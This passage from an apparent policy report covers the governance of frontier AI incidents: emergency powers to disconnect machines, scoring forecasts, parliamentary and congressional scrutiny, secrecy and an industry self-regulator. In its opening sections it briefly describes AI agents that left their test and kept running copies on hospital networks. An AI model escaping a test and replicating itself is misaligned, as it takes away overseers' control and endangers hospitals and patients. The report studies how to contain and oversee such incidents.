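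The Civil Contingencies Act is the broadest law available. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to health services or water supplies. Ministers must show that the need is urgent, that existing law is not enough and that the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, so officials should draft the regulation on disconnecting machines now and have lawyers check it. Once the powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill take effect, ministers could direct a data centre covered by the Bill to disconnect the machines, which would be quicker and much less drastic.

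British orders have little force over machines abroad. Under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, many countries keep a police contact available around the clock, but these officers deal mainly with evidence and suspects. An American letter like the one to Anthropic would control who may use a model but would not stop copies that are already running. The foreign ministry should find out beforehand who in Dublin, Amsterdam or Washington can have a server disconnected at a weekend.

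By Monday evening, ministers will want to announce that the incident is over. The engineers may have found no running copies for 12 hours, but some could still be left. Hospitals should reconnect in small groups, starting with one that can easily return to paper, and the cyber centre should keep watching for several weeks. The company should preserve the agents' records and a secure copy of the model, as investigators will need both to find out why the agents left the test.

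## Checking the committee's work: accuracy, scrutiny and independence

Once investigators know why the agents left their test, somebody should ask whether the committee had warned of anything similar, whether it had told a department to prepare, and whether the department had done so. A committee that asks these questions only after a disaster will learn slowly, so it needs measures that it can check every few months and that outsiders can check too.

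### Measuring the process

The secretariat can count most of what matters about a committee's routine. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Result for the year | What the result could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | 8 of 9 planned | Ministers sent deputies to five of them |
| Commissions completed on time | 14 of 20 | Departments judged six of the 14 themselves, without a test |
| Time from warning to decision | Median 5 days, longest 62 | Warnings that officials never passed on |
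| Gaps from exercises closed | 9 of 12 | Nobody has yet settled who can disconnect a data centre |

The time from warning to decision is probably the most revealing measure. Suppose five warnings took 3, 4, 5, 6 and 62 days. The average is 16 days, which is not close to any of them, and the secretariat should find out what happened to the slowest. The count should start when a tester or analyst first writes the warning down, because much of the delay may come before the secretariat sees it.

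Departments can meet a target without improving security. Britain plans to spend 1.5 per cent of its national income on security and resilience by 2027. At the January hearing of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, asked what new capabilities the money would buy, and said he knew "all the accounting games that can be played". Darren Jones replied that anything beyond existing plans depended on future spending reviews. The committee later concluded that meeting the target would be a limited achievement if it added no capability. Similarly, an American AI company could meet the White House's deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it very little to examine.

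### Scoring forecasts

A committee can hold every meeting on time and still be wrong about the risks. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the *Brier score*, named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

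Suppose officials gave three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average is about 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 someone would score by always saying 0.5. But three forecasts are weak evidence. If the third event had also happened, the score would have been about 0.10, so the secretariat should wait until it has a few dozen results before judging the officials' accuracy.

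The score also needs a sensible comparison. If 5 per cent of the attacks on a list happen, a person who gives every attack a 5 per cent chance will score 0.0475. An analyst who scores 0.06 on the same list has done worse than someone who made no distinctions between the attacks, though 0.06 may look impressive.

A second check is *calibration*, or whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. If officials made 40 such forecasts and 16 of the events happened, instead of the expected eight or so, they are underestimating the danger. Ministers may find this easier to use than a Brier score because it shows whether to raise or lower the next estimate.

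A warning that prompts action can look like a bad forecast. If officials put the chance of an attack on a hospital supplier at 70 per cent and the supplier repairs its software in time, the attack may never happen. Officials should give two probabilities, one if nobody acts and one if the department does what the committee asked. The secretariat can score only the probability that matches what the department did, but the record will at least show that the warning came with a remedy.

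### Why rare catastrophes need other tests

The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of the gravest risks, because an official who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero every year would have a perfect score until one happened.

Waiting longer does little to show which estimate of a rare event is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the event at 0.1 per cent and another at 1 per cent. After ten years without it, the evidence would favour the first expert by only about 1.1 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take roughly 330 such years, and AI would have changed beyond recognition long before then.

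The committee can instead score its estimates for the steps that lead to a catastrophe. The estimate for an attack on benefit payments included a 35 per cent chance that the back-ups would fail. If the ministry runs 20 realistic tests and the back-ups fail in 12, that figure is probably too low. Officials can also forecast whether a model will take over the copy of a hospital network by June, whether someone will sell a working jailbreak within a month of a release, or how many near misses companies will report.

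Accuracy on these questions is evidence about the parts of an estimate, but it doesn't prove that the whole is right. A disaster may follow a path that nobody listed, and people's short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. An outside panel should therefore also review the reasoning every year, while nobody knows the outcome, because almost any earlier doubt looks like foresight after a disaster.

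### Who answers to Parliament

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, has the best outside view of Britain's National Security Council. In March 2026 it reported on the strategy the government had published the previous June. It found that it was unclear which departments were responsible for which parts of the strategy, and doubted that the Cabinet Office's arrangements were strong enough to make departments deliver. The published strategy also lacked a timetable. The committee's members accepted that the government might have dates it could not safely publish, but they could not judge progress without them.

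They also had trouble finding someone to question. The committee said this was the first parliament in which the National Security Adviser had not given evidence in public. The technology ministry declined to send a minister to the January hearing, on the grounds that each department should answer for the technology in its own area, which did not help the committee find out who was responsible for AI. The technology secretary later agreed to appear, but not in time for the report.

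The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked for annual progress updates, fixed dates for departments to report to the National Security Adviser, and a published list naming the minister responsible for each commitment. In its reply, which the committee published on 24 June, the government said it had set objectives, given each one a lead department and assisting departments, and required periodic reports. It offered to update the committee in public, and in confidence where appropriate. It said ministers should attend when called, but that the government should be able to decide which ones.

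The offer of confidential sessions is useful, and the committee wanted lead departments, but the reply did not promise the list of names. Four weeks later Burnham's government abolished the technology ministry. Its share of the work must have moved, and MPs had no published list to help them track it.

The committee has also had little information about the council itself. Jones said at the January hearing that he understood members could see headlines from the council's agendas, but not its minutes. The chair told him that this had not yet happened, and Jones promised to look into it. Even the headlines would have shown members how often the council discussed AI.

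### Congress, auditors and inquiries

Congress has more formal power over American security bodies. It controls their budgets, and the law requires the president to keep its two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The National Security Adviser is harder for Congress to question, because the post needs no Senate confirmation and its holders have usually declined to testify. Marco Rubio, who holds both posts, appears before Congress as Secretary of State but can still refuse to discuss his advice to the president.

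NSPM-11 makes agency heads and military commanders accountable for the AI their people use. This gives Congress someone to hold to account, but the officer responsible for a failure may also be the one who reports it. In their assessment of the memorandum, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to act as a check. Nguyen wants it to write the accountability rules into law and fund independent evaluation.

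Auditors can check work that legislators have no time to read. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first assessments of AI risk to sectors such as energy and water. Every assessment described uses of AI, but none measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. A minister could miss this kind of fault in a well-written paper. The office also publishes the status of its recommendations, so anyone can see which an agency has not acted on.

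Britain's National Audit Office did similar work on cyber defence. In January 2025 it reported that independent assessors had found significant gaps in 58 critical government systems, and that departments had at least 228 outdated systems but the government did not know how vulnerable they were. A security committee could have used that report to decide what to commission next, almost two years before the attack on the work and pensions ministry.

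American agencies also have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without the notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Also in January 2025, the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that had published a blunt report on Microsoft's security failures and was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

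Public inquiries are more thorough but slow. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report came more than four years after the virus reached Britain. If an AI committee waited that long for lessons, the models they covered would no longer be in use. A small standing team of investigators would suit AI better. Like air accident investigators, it could start work within days and publish early findings without assigning blame.

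### What has to stay secret

Some of the committee's evidence must remain classified. Publishing an informant's report could get the informant killed, and publishing a software flaw before it is fixed would show criminals where to attack. Ministers also need to disagree in private, and they had reason to speak less freely after the Huawei decision was leaked.

But secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. The British government completed an audit of its relations with China in June 2025 but did not publish it. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, said disclosing most of the detail would damage the national interest. Lord Patten, the last governor of Hong Kong, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that universities, local councils and technology firms needed to read the audit to coordinate their dealings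 with China. Lammy may well have been right about the detail, but universities could have learned from a ten-page public version which kinds of research partnership to avoid.

Published risk registers and letters help people prepare and let outsiders spot mistakes. In 2026, for example, anyone could see that the impact score for a water failure rose from the bottom of the scale to the top, and could ask why. However, the government chooses what to publish, and a register doesn't show the warnings that officials left out.

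In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose three levels of disclosure for AI tests: public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A hospital could learn that a model had a high rating for hacking without learning how to hack with it. They want the rules in place before the first finding is classified, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

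Legislators with access to secret material can check some of the rest. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies and parts of the Cabinet Office. Its report on Russia, published in July 2020, found that the government had not sought evidence of interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which people without access would have struggled to establish. But the prime minister had received the report nine months before Parliament did, and a delay that long would make a warning about an AI model useless. The government should confirm that the committee may examine the AI Security Institute's secret work, and set a deadline for clearing the committee's reports.

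Access is of limited use without expert help. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was briefed on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice president that he could not fully evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules prevented him from consulting his staff. A legislator reading about a stolen AI model would have the same problem, so oversight committees need technical advisers with security clearance, as ministers do.

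### Evidence and experts from the companies

The AI companies control access to their models and records, employ many of the best experts, and will hire and pay the auditors promised under the White House accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls the companies must describe by 31 December should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is the right aim after the summer's break-ins, but each company will define "unexpected" for itself unless someone else defines it first.

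Advisers should publish their financial interests and past employers, and leave the room when the committee discusses a company that has paid them in the past two years. Banning everyone with links to the industry would leave too few people who understand the models, but at least one adviser on each panel should never have worked for an AI developer. Pay is a harder problem. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the cost of a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, far more than any civil service pays.

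### The proposal for a self-regulator

High salaries are one reason many people want the industry to fund its own regulator. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulator that Jay Clayton oversaw as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers have to join, and the commission must approve FINRA's rules and can change them.

Demis Hassabis proposed an AI version in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its money. The body would eventually write tests that the companies had not seen, and it could also coordinate a slowdown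 in development.

The plan has since lost its government supervisor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to start their own body by early 2027, after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Some people in the industry fear the standards could become a barrier to those competitors.

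Supporters argue that industry experts can write rules faster than a government can, and update them as models change. Companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a formal body would at least bring that influence into the open. The body would do so only if it published its proposals and let outsiders object.

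The main objection is that companies would be paying the organisations that judge them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose investments they rated. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) also draws on finance, and accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but not as a substitute for public oversight. In a conservative objection, an earlier article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) called such organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state", private bodies with powers that belong to government.

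The proposed safeguards deal with different parts of the problem:

- **Board.** Thomas wants independent members to outnumber the industry's by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.
- **Supervisor.** Under Thomas's plan, a government agency could demand a rule by a set date and write its own if the industry's answer was inadequate.
- **Money.** Thomas would put a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten to stop paying. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let the industry pay for shared testing tools but not for the people who define what "safe" means.
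- **Access.** The same three experts would tie several years of funding to access to models, including those that a company uses only internally.

The supervisor matters most, because an independent board can lose its influence if members are free to leave. Making membership compulsory would require a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, describes three other proposals before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. A public regulator would be easier to hold to account, but it would still need the industry's engineers and could change its policy with each president.

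A security committee may have to deal with an industry body before any such law passes. It should treat the body's certificates as evidence from the companies and have the government's testers recheck a random sample. If 4 of 20 certificates were wrong, a random check of five would have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The testers would need the same version of each model the industry body examined, so the government should make that access a condition of relying on the certificates.
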